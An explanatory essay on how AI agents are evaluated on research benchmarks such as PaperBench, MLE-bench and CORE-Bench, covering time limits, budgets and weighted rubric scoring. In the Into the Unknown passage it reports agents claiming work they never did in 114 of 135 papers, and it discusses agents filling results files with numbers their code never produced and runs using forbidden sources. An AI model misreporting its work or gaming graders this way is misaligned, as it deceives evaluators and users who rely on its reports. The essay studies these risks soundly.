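# Time limits and scoring rubrics in evaluating AI agents on research tasks

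## What research benchmarks ask of an AI agent

A research benchmark for AI agents is a fixed set of research tasks and a procedure for scoring what an agent produces on each one. Most of the tasks come from machine learning, where an agent can run experiments entirely on computers. In many benchmarks, the attempt ends after a set number of hours, and a program, a person or another language model scores what the agent has produced.

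In this setting, an agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model reads the task and writes a command, a program runs the command and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. The surrounding program is the scaffold, which many authors call a harness. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) lists its parts as prompts, tools, memory mechanisms and control logic, and the control logic includes the rule for ending the loop.

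The loop itself does a good deal of the work. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, had OpenAI's model GPT-4o fill in missing pieces of research code under two arrangements. When the model went through a fixed sequence of steps it passed 8.3% of the tasks, and when it could choose each next action in the light of the last result it passed 35.3%. Their explanation is debugging: about 69% of the agents' first attempts crashed, and an agent in a loop can read the error message and try again. (The gain was much smaller for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers.)

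The choice of scaffold matters too, sometimes more than the choice of model. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-4o on the same machine-learning competitions in three scaffolds, and it won medals in 8.7%, 4.4% and 0.8% of them. Scaffolds still made a large difference for stronger models in June 2026, when Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found that GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in one scaffold and 51.3% in another on tasks of rerunning published code. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in the scaffold where GPT-5.4 scored 51.3%. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* concludes that a test of "an agent" is a test of the model and scaffold together.

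### One attempt from start to finish

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that OpenAI released in April 2025, documents an attempt from start to finish. The agent's task is to replicate the experiments in one of 20 papers chosen from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning.

The agent gets a folder with the paper, a page of clarifications from the paper's authors, and instructions. It has a computer with one graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip used to train models), an internet connection, and credit for online services the experiments may need. It is not allowed to open the authors' code. Starace and colleagues searched the logs for forbidden web addresses and gave a zero to the 10 of 646 runs that used them. The agent also does not see the grading criteria, so it has to infer from the paper what a replication should contain.

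The agent then runs shell commands and Python code, browses the web and pages through long files until it stops on its own or reaches the time limit. The time limit is the wall-clock time allowed for one attempt, which was twelve hours in the main PaperBench runs. Some evaluators also set a token budget, a cap on how many tokens (words or fragments of words) the model can process and generate during the attempt. Evaluators can also combine several limits. Kim and colleagues stopped their agents at 50 actions, 30 minutes or one dollar of model use, whichever came first.

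When time runs out, the agent's folder becomes the submission, finished or not. It should contain code and a script that regenerates the paper's results. The evaluators copy the folder to a fresh machine and run the script there. This reproduction run guards against an agent filling a results file with plausible numbers that its code never produced. Anthropic similarly distinguishes a booking agent's claim that it has reserved a flight from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database.

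Finally, a judge, either a person or a language model, grades the submission against a rubric, a weighted tree of requirements whose smallest items each pass or fail. The score is the weighted share of passes. Starace and colleagues used a language model as judge because human experts had needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt.

### Four kinds of research task

"Research" can mean anything from running someone else's program to answering an open question, so benchmarks differ in what the agent receives and what the grader can compare its result with.

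The least open-ended task is to rerun a paper's own code. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) has 270 such tasks, based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, with three levels of difficulty for each paper. At the hardest level, the agent receives the code, the data and a file of general instructions. It must install the right software, work out which command to run, and answer questions about the output, such as what accuracy a model reached. Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times. An answer counts as correct if it falls within the range predicted from those runs, and the agent must answer every question correctly to pass the task.

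In 2024 the best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks. On the corrected 39-task version of the benchmark, Nadgir and colleagues report one agent at 100% and several at 97.4%, so accuracy on this kind of task no longer separates the leading systems. These results don't show that agents can rerun any published study, because Siegel and colleagues drew their papers from a repository of projects known to work and kept only code that finished within 45 minutes. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) objects to this as a selection bias, and reports that in some fields more than half of computational results fail to reproduce even with the original code and data.

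An agent replicating a paper from scratch has only the paper's description, not its code. It must write the programs, run the experiments and obtain results that agree with the published ones. PaperBench sets tasks of this kind, and its designers estimate that each replication takes a human expert at least several days. Kim and colleagues tested a task between rerunning and replicating, in which agents had to restore functions deleted from working research code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 36.5% of the tasks with one function missing and 9.6% with two missing. The models are old and the functions came from only four papers, so the steep drop matters more than the exact percentages.

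In another kind of task, the agent tries to improve a numerical score. MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. The agent trains a model and submits a file of predictions, and Chan and colleagues award it a bronze, silver or gold medal according to where its result would have ranked among the human entries. Before submitting, the agent can check only that its file has a valid format. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in research engineering. According to Starace and colleagues, on most of them the agent can call a scoring function to check its score during the attempt. AIRS-Bench, a 2026 set of 20 machine-learning tasks, compares agents with published research instead of human competitors. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes its scale as based on the worst result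 of any agent and the best published result.

In all these tasks, a person has already done the work, or something close to it, and the grader can compare the agent's work with it. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) wanted tasks with no such work to compare against. They asked scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose follow-up studies to their own papers that nobody had published, and to list the conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet. The conditions became a rubric. Unlike in PaperBench, the agents knew the conditions in advance, and they had no time limit. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 papers met every condition. In 114 of them, the judge found a breach of the integrity rules, such as a claim of work that the agent had never done.

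That zero needs some care. GPT-6 Astra passed about 84% of the items that concerned the research itself, and an average over items would have made it look like a strong candidate. The scientists' conditions were necessary ones, however, and a paper that misses one of them has missed the bar. (GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so the best-scoring agent was in effect marking its own work along with everyone else's.)

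In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use per question. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. Each rejected the agent's paper, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading, but their complaints were specific, such as that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

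The boundaries between these kinds of task are chosen for convenience. *ResearchGym* (2026), for example, puts idea-generation benchmarks in a separate category.

### Why developers and evaluators measure research ability

Part of the motive for testing whether agents can reproduce papers is practical. Checking whether a result can be reproduced takes expertise and a lot of work. Siegel and colleagues suggest that authors could use agents for this before they publish, and that conference organisers and journal editors could do the same when they assess submissions. Nadgir and colleagues found some evidence that this would help. In their small randomised experiment, people who worked with an agent reproduced papers in less than half the time taken by people who worked alone.

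The larger motive is that machine-learning research produces better AI systems. If agents can do this research, they can speed up the development of their successors, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that many forecasts of very rapid AI progress depend on that possibility. Starace and colleagues see benefits in it, including faster work on AI safety, but also a danger that new capabilities will arrive before anyone has had time to assess their risks.

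AI companies have written policies, usually called safety frameworks, that tie a model's capabilities to the safeguards it requires. Starace and colleagues propose PaperBench as a measure for three of these frameworks, in their 2023 and 2024 versions: for model autonomy in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for autonomous capabilities in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and for machine-learning research and development in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Chan and colleagues had named the same three for MLE-bench. These are suggestions by the benchmarks' designers, who worked at OpenAI, and they don't show that any company bases decisions on the scores. But if a company did, and mistook a low score caused by a short time limit for a lack of ability, it might leave out a safeguard that it needs.

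### Three lengths of time that are easy to confuse

The word "hours" has three meanings in this field. The simplest is a time limit, which stops the agent whether or not it has finished, as in a written exam.

The time a human would need for a task does not depend on how long an agent is given to do it. In MLE-bench, every agent has up to 24 hours, while Chan and colleagues sort the competitions by whether an experienced engineer would need under two hours, two to ten hours, or more than ten hours to produce a sensible solution, excluding the time models take to train. On the easy competitions, the agent's limit is therefore more than twelve times the engineer's working time. On PaperBench, the agent has only twelve hours for work that would take an expert several days.

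The time horizon is the property of an agent that people most often get wrong. Imagine a child who finishes nearly all the jigsaw puzzles that take an adult ten minutes, about half of those that take an adult forty minutes, and hardly any that take an adult three hours. Her time horizon is forty minutes, regardless of how long she spends on a puzzle herself.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, a measure developed at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The usual version is the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in the time that skilled humans typically take, at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs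 the agent on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. An agent's success rate can still vary widely among tasks close to its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between an hour and a half and three hours, it always solved roughly a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

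In a note on the limits of the time-horizon measure, METR (2026) lists first the misreading that the horizon is how long an AI system can work independently. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's own runs also have a time limit and a token budget, and its staff check afterwards whether the budget was large enough. One evaluation can therefore involve a horizon, the agent's actual working time and a time limit, and a twelve-hour limit does not show whether the agent's horizon is twelve minutes or twelve days.

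This also means that nobody can tell whether a time limit is generous just by comparing it with how long a human takes. The best agent in the main PaperBench experiment, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% after at most twelve hours on papers that take an expert several days. Agents write code faster than experts do, so twelve hours might have been plenty, and this agent might not have completed the missing 79% even in a month. It might also have completed some of it with a few more hours. The score would be 21.0% in either case, so it does not show whether the agent was limited by ability or by time.

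## Why benchmarks set a time limit and what the clock counts

A longer run might have shown whether the PaperBench agent lacked ability or only time. The rules would have allowed one, because PaperBench does not limit an agent's runtime or computing power and only encourages researchers to report what they used. Starace and colleagues chose twelve hours for their own experiments "for practical reasons", according to a footnote. A researcher could give an agent a week per paper and still be running PaperBench, so it is worth checking how long each agent ran before comparing two scores.

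"Practical reasons" could mean that evaluators want to save money, treat agents equally, compare them with people, or find out how fast they are. Some of these reasons support a time limit better than others.

### Saving money

The company that runs a model charges for every call an agent makes to it. Starace and colleagues estimate that one twelve-hour attempt with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, cost $400 in such fees, or $8,000 for one attempt at each of the 20 papers. Grading added about $66 per paper. They ran each agent three times on every paper because results vary a lot between runs. At these early 2025 prices, that comes to about $28,000 for one agent, including grading.

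Longer runs cost more. *MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built for the Kaggle competitions of MLE-bench. Its 24-hour version cost $60.5 and its 4-hour version cost $9.6, so the cost rose roughly in proportion to the running time.

A time limit also caps how long each run can occupy a GPU. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on seven machine-learning tasks, five times each, with limits between 40 and 120 minutes. Across all runs, those limits add up to 245 hours on a GPU. With twelve hours per task, the same experiment could have kept one GPU busy for four months.

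Cost is a good reason to set some limit, but it doesn't favour any particular number of hours. A limit in hours also doesn't control spending very well, because some models cost far more per hour than others. An evaluator who worried only about money could cap spending instead.

### Treating agents equally

If one agent works for an hour and another for a week, the second may score higher just because it had more time. Giving both the same time limit rules out that explanation. But Kampa and colleagues call results comparable only when the agents also have the same hardware, which is easy to forget, and the same evaluation rules.

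Two versions of MARS had the same 24-hour limit but different hardware. The first ran on one A100 GPU and won medals in 56.0% of the MLE-bench competitions. Chen and colleagues also built a larger version with two newer GPUs and four times as many processor cores, which ran two searches for a solution in parallel and won medals in 62.7%. They changed the hardware and the search together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. A leaderboard that recorded only the time limit would list the two versions as having worked under the same conditions.

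### Comparing agents with people

A limit in hours seems like a natural way to compare an agent with a person, since both can work for twelve hours. For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues recruited people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning, and recorded their working time on timesheets. The timesheets included hours when a participant's computer ran an experiment overnight, just as the agent's clock keeps running while a model trains.

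The human and agent hours are not exactly comparable. The participants worked part-time over as much as four weeks, so they could think about the paper between sessions, and they could not have logged that time. The agent's twelve hours are continuous. A person's twelve logged hours may therefore leave out some thinking, though it is hard to say how much.

### Measuring speed itself

*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) limits time for a different reason. It tests agents on four Kaggle competitions with tabular data (the kind that fits in a spreadsheet) and gives them 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds. Pinchuk considers producing a fast baseline, a simple solution that works, to be a different capability from improving a solution step by step. In four minutes an agent may not have time for more than a baseline, but in twenty it can try several approaches and refine the best one. An agent could be good at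 one capability and poor at the other, and a single generous limit would hide the difference.

I find that the most convincing argument for a short limit would need cleaner evidence than these runs give.

The instructions change with the time limit. In the 1,200-second runs, they steer the agent towards XGBoost, a popular method for tabular data, so a difference in results between short and long runs may not be due to the extra time.

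Speed does have practical value. Chen and colleagues point out that a gain of 0.1% in accuracy is often useless if training then takes ten hours instead of one, and they built this judgement into MARS. The agent gives every solution it tries a reward

R = G × (t / L)^w

where G is the solution's performance, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 among the solutions tried so far, t is the time its code took to run, L is the longest time allowed for that run, and w is −0.07. Because w is negative, a shorter t means a larger reward. Of two equally accurate solutions, one that runs in an hour earns about 10% more than one that runs in four. The weight has to be small. At −0.15, the search drifted towards trivial solutions whose only merit was that they ran quickly.

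However, this reward exists only inside MARS. MLE-bench awards the same medal whether an agent finishes in two hours or uses all 24, and PaperBench gives no credit for saved time either. A single limit can show that an agent was fast enough to complete a certain amount of work within that limit. To measure its speed, evaluators have to try several limits or record when each result appeared.

### Limits in use

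The longest time limit in the table is 360 times the shortest, partly because the tasks vary so much. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) had agents reproduce numerical results from 20 astrophysics papers. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had them write new tasks that could be used to train another model.

| Benchmark | Limit for one attempt | Hardware | Other limits | Source |
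|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | 12 hours, in the designers' own runs | one A10 GPU | $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's services | Starace and colleagues |
| ReplicationBench | 6 hours | papers chosen to suit a 4-core processor and one GPU | 5 million tokens | Ye and colleagues |
| MLE-bench | 24 hours | one A100 GPU (40 GB) and 12 virtual processor cores, in the MARS runs | no calls to outside language models | Chen and colleagues |
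| 1GC-7RC | 40 to 120 minutes, depending on the task | one reserved A100 GPU (80 GB) and 16 processor cores | no internet access | Kampa and colleagues |
| AutoDataBench | 45 minutes by default | no tasks that need a GPU | calls to one specified model only | Luo and colleagues |
| TML-bench | 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds | not given in the protocol | no internet access | Pinchuk |

In comparing older benchmarks, Kampa and colleagues list an 8-hour time limit for RE-Bench and no time limit for MLAgentBench, a set of 13 machine-learning tasks.

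Designers also choose tasks to fit the time. Ye and colleagues accepted only papers whose main results take less than six hours to compute on a modest machine. If a few of a paper's calculations took too much computing, its authors supplied the intermediate results and the agents started from there. Kampa and colleagues wanted agents to train every model from scratch, but made an exception for image segmentation (labelling each pixel of a picture) because nobody could train a competitive model from scratch in the 80 minutes available. The time limit therefore also influences the results by keeping some kinds of research out of the benchmark.

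### What uses up the time

An agent spends part of its time waiting for the model to respond and part running code, and Ye and colleagues count both towards their six-hour limit. MLE-bench's 24 hours cover the whole job, from preparing the data to producing the final predictions. Work that the evaluators do before or after the attempt usually doesn't count towards the agent's time limit. Ye and colleagues download the datasets in advance, Pinchuk stops the clock before he checks and scores the submission, and PaperBench sets a separate limit for its reproduction run.

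If an agent has twelve hours, and in a typical step it waits 30 seconds for the model and then 60 seconds for a command to finish, it can take 480 steps. On a busier service where each response takes 90 seconds, the same agent can take only 288. A slower GPU could reduce the number of steps just as much. If responses still take 30 seconds but each command takes 120, the total is again 288, and with both delays it falls to 205.

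If this agent needs 350 steps to get a paper's main experiment working, it will succeed in the first setting and fail in all the others. Nothing about the model or its instructions has changed. (The numbers are invented, and a real agent can soften the effect by writing code while a model trains in the background.)

Evaluators can correct for some of this. When a request to the model failed, usually because of a server error or a rate limit (a cap on how many requests a customer may send), Starace and colleagues did not count the time the scaffold spent retrying. This seems right, since these failures don't reflect an agent's research ability. But the correction covers only failed requests, so a slow response still uses up the agent's time. It also didn't help when rate limits prevented them from completing their runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so that model has no score in their main experiment.

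Waiting for hardware raises the same problem. Kampa and colleagues reserved a GPU, so the agent did not have to wait behind other people's jobs. On a shared machine, an experiment might wait in a queue for an hour while the clock ran, and evaluators would have to decide whether to count that hour toward the time limit.

In AutoDataBench, the agent has to write a task that another model solves only some of the time. It can check a draft's difficulty only by waiting while that model attempts it. If one attempt takes up a large part of the 45 minutes, the agent can't revise the draft and test it again, however sensible its method. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this limitation comes from their design, not the agents.

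### What happens at the deadline

In PaperBench, half a replication can still earn points. Other benchmarks treat unfinished work quite differently.

In 1GC-7RC, the program that runs the benchmark stops the agent after a 30-second grace period, looks for saved copies of the models it has trained, and scores the best one. An agent therefore loses any progress it made since its last save, or all of its progress if it never saved. In one run, an agent based on Qwen 3.6+ correctly diagnosed a bug in its image handling and wrote three corrected training scripts, but none of them finished in time and the run produced no score despite the correct diagnosis.

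Pinchuk is stricter. Apart from a small allowance for imprecise timing, he records an overrun as a timeout even if the agent has already written a valid submission file. For each model, competition and limit, he reports the median score of the first five successful runs, so a timeout lowers the model's success rate but doesn't change its performance score. A model that often runs late can therefore rank high on performance, and readers have to check the success rates to notice.

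AutoDataBench gives an empty submission a score of zero. Luo and colleagues found in the logs that some agents spent so long perfecting their reference answer to a task that, in the worst cases, they never saved the task itself.

### Whether the agent knows how much time is left

A language model has no clock, so an agent can take a deadline into account only if its instructions include the deadline or a tool reports the time. Some tasks state the limit in their text. For example, Luo and colleagues reprint a physics task from the benchmark Terminal-Bench-Science that gives the limit as 18,000 seconds, or five hours. This helps the agent plan at the start, but it must then keep track of the time itself.

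Luo and colleagues go further and tell the agent its total time and how to check how much remains. Even so, all five of their agents spent most of the session reading records of the other model's earlier attempts, left the testing of their own task to the last few minutes, and often didn't finish it. Starace and colleagues saw something similar in older models, none of which planned its replication around the limited time.

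This makes a low score harder to interpret. An agent may run out of time because the work is too long or because it used its time badly. A good evaluation should detect bad use of time, but evaluators can blame the agent's planning only if they gave it the means to plan.

### Limits in hours, tokens or dollars

An evaluator can hold resources other than time equal across agents. A wall-clock limit gives every agent the same maximum time from start to finish, but the number of steps, the amount of text and the cost can still vary. They varied widely in AutoDataBench. The five agents took between 41 and 48 minutes per attempt on average, but the most expensive, GPT-5.6 Sol, used $5.77 worth of tokens per attempt, while DeepSeek V4 Pro used $0.50.

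Under a token budget, the provider's speed doesn't matter, so the busy service in the example above wouldn't put the agent at a disadvantage. But a token budget hardly accounts for the agent's experiments. Starting a training run takes the same few tokens whether the run lasts five minutes or five days, so an agent with a fast GPU, or an evaluator willing to wait, can do far more research with the same number of tokens. Tokens are also a poor measure of expense, because providers charge very different prices for them. Ye and colleagues use both a token budget and a time limit, though most of their agents stopped before reaching either.

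A dollar budget suits someone who wants to know what a given sum will buy. It lets a cheap model take many more steps than an expensive one, which is fair if money is the constraint. But prices change. Luo and colleagues calculated their costs from September 2026 list prices, and the same sum may buy a different amount of work a year later.

Technical faults can also distort a bill. Providers usually charge less for text that a model has recently processed, because they keep it in a cache. For one of the five agents, GLM-5.3, the cache never worked, and the experiment cost $746.55. Luo and colleagues estimate that it would have cost $168.20 if the cache had worked as it did for the other agents, and they use the lower figure. If they had set a dollar limit instead of a time limit, the fault could have stopped the agent with less than a quarter of its work done.

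The choice of budget can reverse a ranking. Luo and colleagues calculated the time and money each agent needed to produce one usable task, including failed attempts. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the cheapest at $4.81 but the slowest at 410 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol was the fastest at 202 minutes but the most expensive at $27.69. Each agent produced only about five to ten usable tasks in 48 attempts, so these figures could easily shift. The dollar amounts also leave out the calls that agents made to the other model while testing their drafts. Still, the gap is wide enough that an evaluator short of time would probably choose a different agent than one short of money.

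## How a rubric turns an attempt into a score

Whichever limit ends an attempt, the evaluators must then score the files it produced. This is easy for a Kaggle competition, because a program can measure how accurate the predictions are. A half-finished replication is much harder to score. It might contain a correct algorithm, a training script that crashes and one of five tables of results.

PaperBench handles this with a separate rubric, or weighted tree of requirements, for each of its 20 papers.

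### From the whole paper to a single item

The broadest requirement, that the submission has reproduced the paper, is at the top of the tree. It splits into large parts of the job, such as setting up the data or implementing the methods, and each of these splits into narrower requirements.

One of the 20 papers introduces functional reward encoding (FRE), a method for reinforcement learning (training a program through rewards). One path down the paper's rubric tree goes from the whole paper to the methods, the FRE architecture, a network with an encoder and a decoder, and then the encoder. It ends with the requirement that the encoder sort each reward into one of 32 bins by a particular formula. Each requirement at the end of a branch is a rubric item, which the judge scores 1 if the submission meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

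The judge marks only the items, and every requirement higher up gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it. The people who wrote the rubric set each weight according to how important the requirement is compared with the others under the same parent. If a parent has two children with weights 3 and 1, and they score 0.5 and 1, the parent scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 0.625. The score at the top of the tree is the Replication Score for that paper. PaperBench's main result for an agent is the average Replication Score over all the papers.

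The same calculation also works from the top down, which makes it easier to see what an item is worth. Divide each requirement's weight by the total weight of its sibling group, including itself. An item's share of the total score is the product of these fractions along its path:

share of item i = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_d

where f₁ belongs to the requirement just below the top and f_d to the item itself. Then

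Replication Score = Σ (share of item i × pᵢ)

where pᵢ is 1 if the item passes and 0 if it fails. The shares add up to 1, so a score of 100% means that every item passed.

An item's own weight is therefore a poor guide to its value. An item with a weight of 5 at the bottom of a minor branch can be worth less than an item with a weight of 1 near the top. The weight also doesn't necessarily reflect difficulty. Starace and colleagues weighted requirements by their importance to the paper, so an hour's work can earn the same credit as a day's work.

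*PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a benchmark of replication in several scientific disciplines, calculates shares the same way but lets an item score anything between 0 and 1. The judge therefore doesn't have to round nearly correct work up or down.

### Code, execution and results

The instructions for PaperBench's agents explain the grading with an imaginary paper that counts the letter r in the word "strawberry" and finds three. A replication passes the first check if it contains a program that counts the letter, the second if the reproduction script runs that program, and the third if the resulting file contains the number 3. The real rubrics use the same three types of check, called Code Development, Execution and Result Match.

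Starace and colleagues illustrate rubric items with a paper on forecasting which examples a language model will forget when someone updates it. For a Code Development item, the submission must contain code that runs a particular language model on a test set, grades its answers and builds two datasets from the grades. For an Execution item, the reproduction script must have tested one forecasting method on every combination of model, dataset and training method in one of the paper's tables, and recorded the scores. For a Result Match item, removing one component of the method must lower the average score in every setup, as it did in the paper.

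| Item type | What the judge decides | Files the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| Code Development | whether the code appears to be a correct implementation | documentation, source code, reproduction script |
| Execution | whether running the script led to this step being carried out | documentation, source code, reproduction script, log of the run |
| Result Match | whether the outcome agrees with the paper | documentation, reproduction script, log of the run, files that the run created or changed |

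A submission without a reproduction script fails every Execution and Result Match item, however good its code is. If there is a script, its results don't have to match the published numbers exactly. Starace and colleagues tell the agents that the results should show the same general trends, within a reasonable margin of error.

The judge doesn't see the source code when it marks a Result Match item, so a program that simply printed the paper's numbers could in principle pass some of these items. But it should fail the Code Development items for the methods it left out, which gives some protection against this kind of cheating.

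### A worked example

A rubric for a hypothetical paper has three branches. Branch A (weight 2) covers the four methods described in the paper, branch B (weight 3) covers the main experiment, which tests the first method, and branch C (weight 1) covers a small follow-up that tests the same method again.

| Branch | Fraction of the total | Items and their weights | Share of each item |
|---|---|---|---|
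| A | 2/6 | four code items, weight 1 each | 1/12 (8.3%) |
| B | 3/6 | one code item, weight 1 | 1/8 (12.5%) |
| B | as above | one execution item, weight 1 | 1/8 (12.5%) |
| B | as above | one result item, weight 2 | 1/4 (25.0%) |
| C | 1/6 | one code, one execution and one result item, weight 1 each | 1/18 (5.6%) |

Suppose an agent writes all the code correctly, but its reproduction script fails before any experiment runs. It gets full marks for branch A and passes the code items in the other two branches:

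1/3 + 1/8 + 1/18 = 37/72, or 51.4%

A second agent implements only the first method, runs the main experiment and gets the published result. It passes one item in branch A and everything in branch B, so it scores 1/12 + 1/2, or 58.3%. The two scores are only seven points apart, although the second agent has reproduced the paper's main finding and the first has reproduced nothing. Telling these outcomes apart requires separate scores for the three types of item, which Starace and colleagues report.

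### Why code that never ran earns points

PaperBench defines a submission as replicating a paper if its script reproduces the paper's results. A rubric with only Result Match items would measure exactly that. Starace and colleagues added the other two types so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. Without them, the first agent in the example would score zero, the same as an agent that submitted an empty folder.

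They also considered the opposite, a rubric with only Code Development items. This would be enough in theory, since fully correct code will run and produce the right results, but nobody can be sure that a large program is correct just by reading it.

PaperBench also has a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades only the code. It needs no GPU or reproduction run, and it cuts the cost of grading by about 85%. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on it, compared with 24.4% on the full benchmark with the same scaffold. For o1, the correlation between the two versions was only 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is surprisingly weak, given that the full score includes the code items. Noise between runs probably explains some of this, but the weak correlation is still a reason not to treat good-looking code as a substitute for a replication.

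Because PaperBench gives partial credit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21.0% is its average score across papers, not the share of papers it replicated. PaperBench sets no score at which an attempt counts as a success, so *AgentTime* (2026) lists none for it when comparing how benchmarks grade. As the worked example shows, an agent could average 50% without reproducing a single result.

### How the rubrics were written

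Starace and colleagues approached 42 papers' authors before finding 20 who would help. For each paper, two research engineers drafted a rubric and revised it through several internal reviews. One of the paper's authors then checked it, often over several more rounds. Each rubric took weeks to complete and many tens of hours of work.

The engineers kept splitting requirements until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. This makes the judge's job easier and lets an unfinished attempt earn credit for the parts that work. *AutoSOTA* (2026) describes a system in which a language model does the splitting and usually stops when a requirement's weight falls below a threshold. That rule keeps trivial requirements out of the rubric, but it doesn't ensure that the rest are easy to check.

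Papers also leave things out, so when a description was ambiguous, the engineers asked the paper's author and put the answer in an addendum that the agent receives with the paper. The addendum also lists the parts of the paper the agent can ignore. When necessary, the judge gets a second addendum with reference information that the agent doesn't see.

The agents don't see the rubric. They know only that they can earn partial credit, and that each part of the replication is weighted by its importance to the paper's main contributions. An agent with twelve hours has to judge which experiments matter most, and if it guesses wrong, it may spend most of its time on something worth 2% of the score. This seems reasonable to test, since a researcher replicating a paper has to make the same choice. *PRBench* (2026), a benchmark of replication in physics, also hides its rubric from the agents.

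*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 138 tasks that include programming and research. If a submission scores below 60%, the agent gets feedback on which requirements it missed and why, and can try again. The feedback comes from a language model simulating a user. The scores therefore partly measure how well an agent responds to criticism. PaperBench's agents get no criticism, so they have to notice their own omissions.

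### Counting items

Across the 20 papers, the rubrics contain 8,316 items, or about 416 per paper. Adding up the published counts for each paper gives these totals:

| Item type | Items | Share of all items | Share without the PINN paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Development | 3,674 | 44% | 56% |
| Execution | 4,076 | 49% | 36% |
| Result Match | 566 | 7% | 9% |

The last column leaves out one paper, on physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which learn to solve equations from physics. Its rubric contains nearly half of the benchmark's Execution items (1,815). Without that paper, most rubric items concern code.

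Each paper contributes one twentieth of an agent's average score however long its rubric is, so these percentages are not shares of the score. The PINN paper's rubric has 1,963 items and the shortest has 69, so an average item in the shortest rubric counts about 28 times as much. The mix of items also varies, with Result Match items making up 1% of the PINN rubric and 41% of another paper's.

Within a paper, the weights of the rubric items affect the score more than the number of items does. If one of the code items in the worked example were split into ten smaller ones, the ten together would still be worth 8.3% of the score.

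The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much weight the code items carry. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 35.4% of the available credit on Code Development items, 1.8% on Execution items and 0.7% on Result Match items, for a total of 21.0%. If the total is a weighted sum of those three scores, the code items must carry a little under 60% of the weight. The same calculation for o1, with the scaffold that produced its 24.4%, gives between 51% and 56%. The calculation is simplified because the mix of weights differs between papers, but the estimates suggest that more than half of a typical Replication Score depends on code that the judge has only read.

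### Disagreements about weights

Rubric writers have to judge how much a paper's main experiment should count relative to its methods. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that other versions of their rubrics would be "no less valid".

The choice of weights can greatly change a submission's score and reverse the order of two agents. Suppose a second author thinks the main experiment is nearly all that matters and gives the three branches weights of 1, 4 and 1. The agent that wrote all the code and ran nothing now gets 38.9% instead of 51.4%. If a third author cares mostly about the methods and chooses 4, 1 and 1, the same submission gets 76.4%. The agent that reproduced the main result was ahead under the original weights, but under the third author's it gets only 33.3%.

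These weights are deliberately extreme, and a real author would probably disagree less. Disagreement over weights can still change the score on a rubric with hundreds of items, because the few weights near the top of the tree multiply everything below them. A check by one of the paper's authors makes the weights better informed, but it's still one person's opinion of what matters in their own work.

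Another problem is that some rubric items can pass only if others do. For example, an agent can't get the right result from an experiment whose method it never implemented. PaperBench's rubrics loosely indicate these dependencies by placing later items after the ones they depend on, but they don't record exactly which earlier items each one needs.

In the worked example, both experiments use the first method in branch A. An agent that omits that method but does everything else it can loses the 8.3% for that item and another 48.6% for the execution and result items in branches B and C. It loses 56.9% of the score through one omission, but a reader who saw only the list of failed items might conclude that it had made five separate mistakes. Starace and colleagues suggest that future rubrics could include a graph of these dependencies.

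### Grading only the final results

Some benchmarks avoid most of these disagreements by checking only the numbers the agent's code produces. Ye and colleagues chose this approach for ReplicationBench partly because detailed rubrics cost so much to write and apply. They divided their 20 astrophysics papers into 111 tasks, each with one or more numerical answers. A program marks a number correct if it falls within a tolerance set by the paper's authors, and the agent receives credit for a task only if every number is correct.

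An agent gets credit for a task only if its whole answer is correct. One of the easiest tasks is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions, and the answer is 864,268. A harder one is to find the positions of three peaks in the distribution of black-hole masses, each with an upper and a lower bound. An agent that gets eight of these nine numbers right gets no credit for the task. It can get partial credit for a paper only by solving some of the paper's other tasks, some of which are much easier than others.

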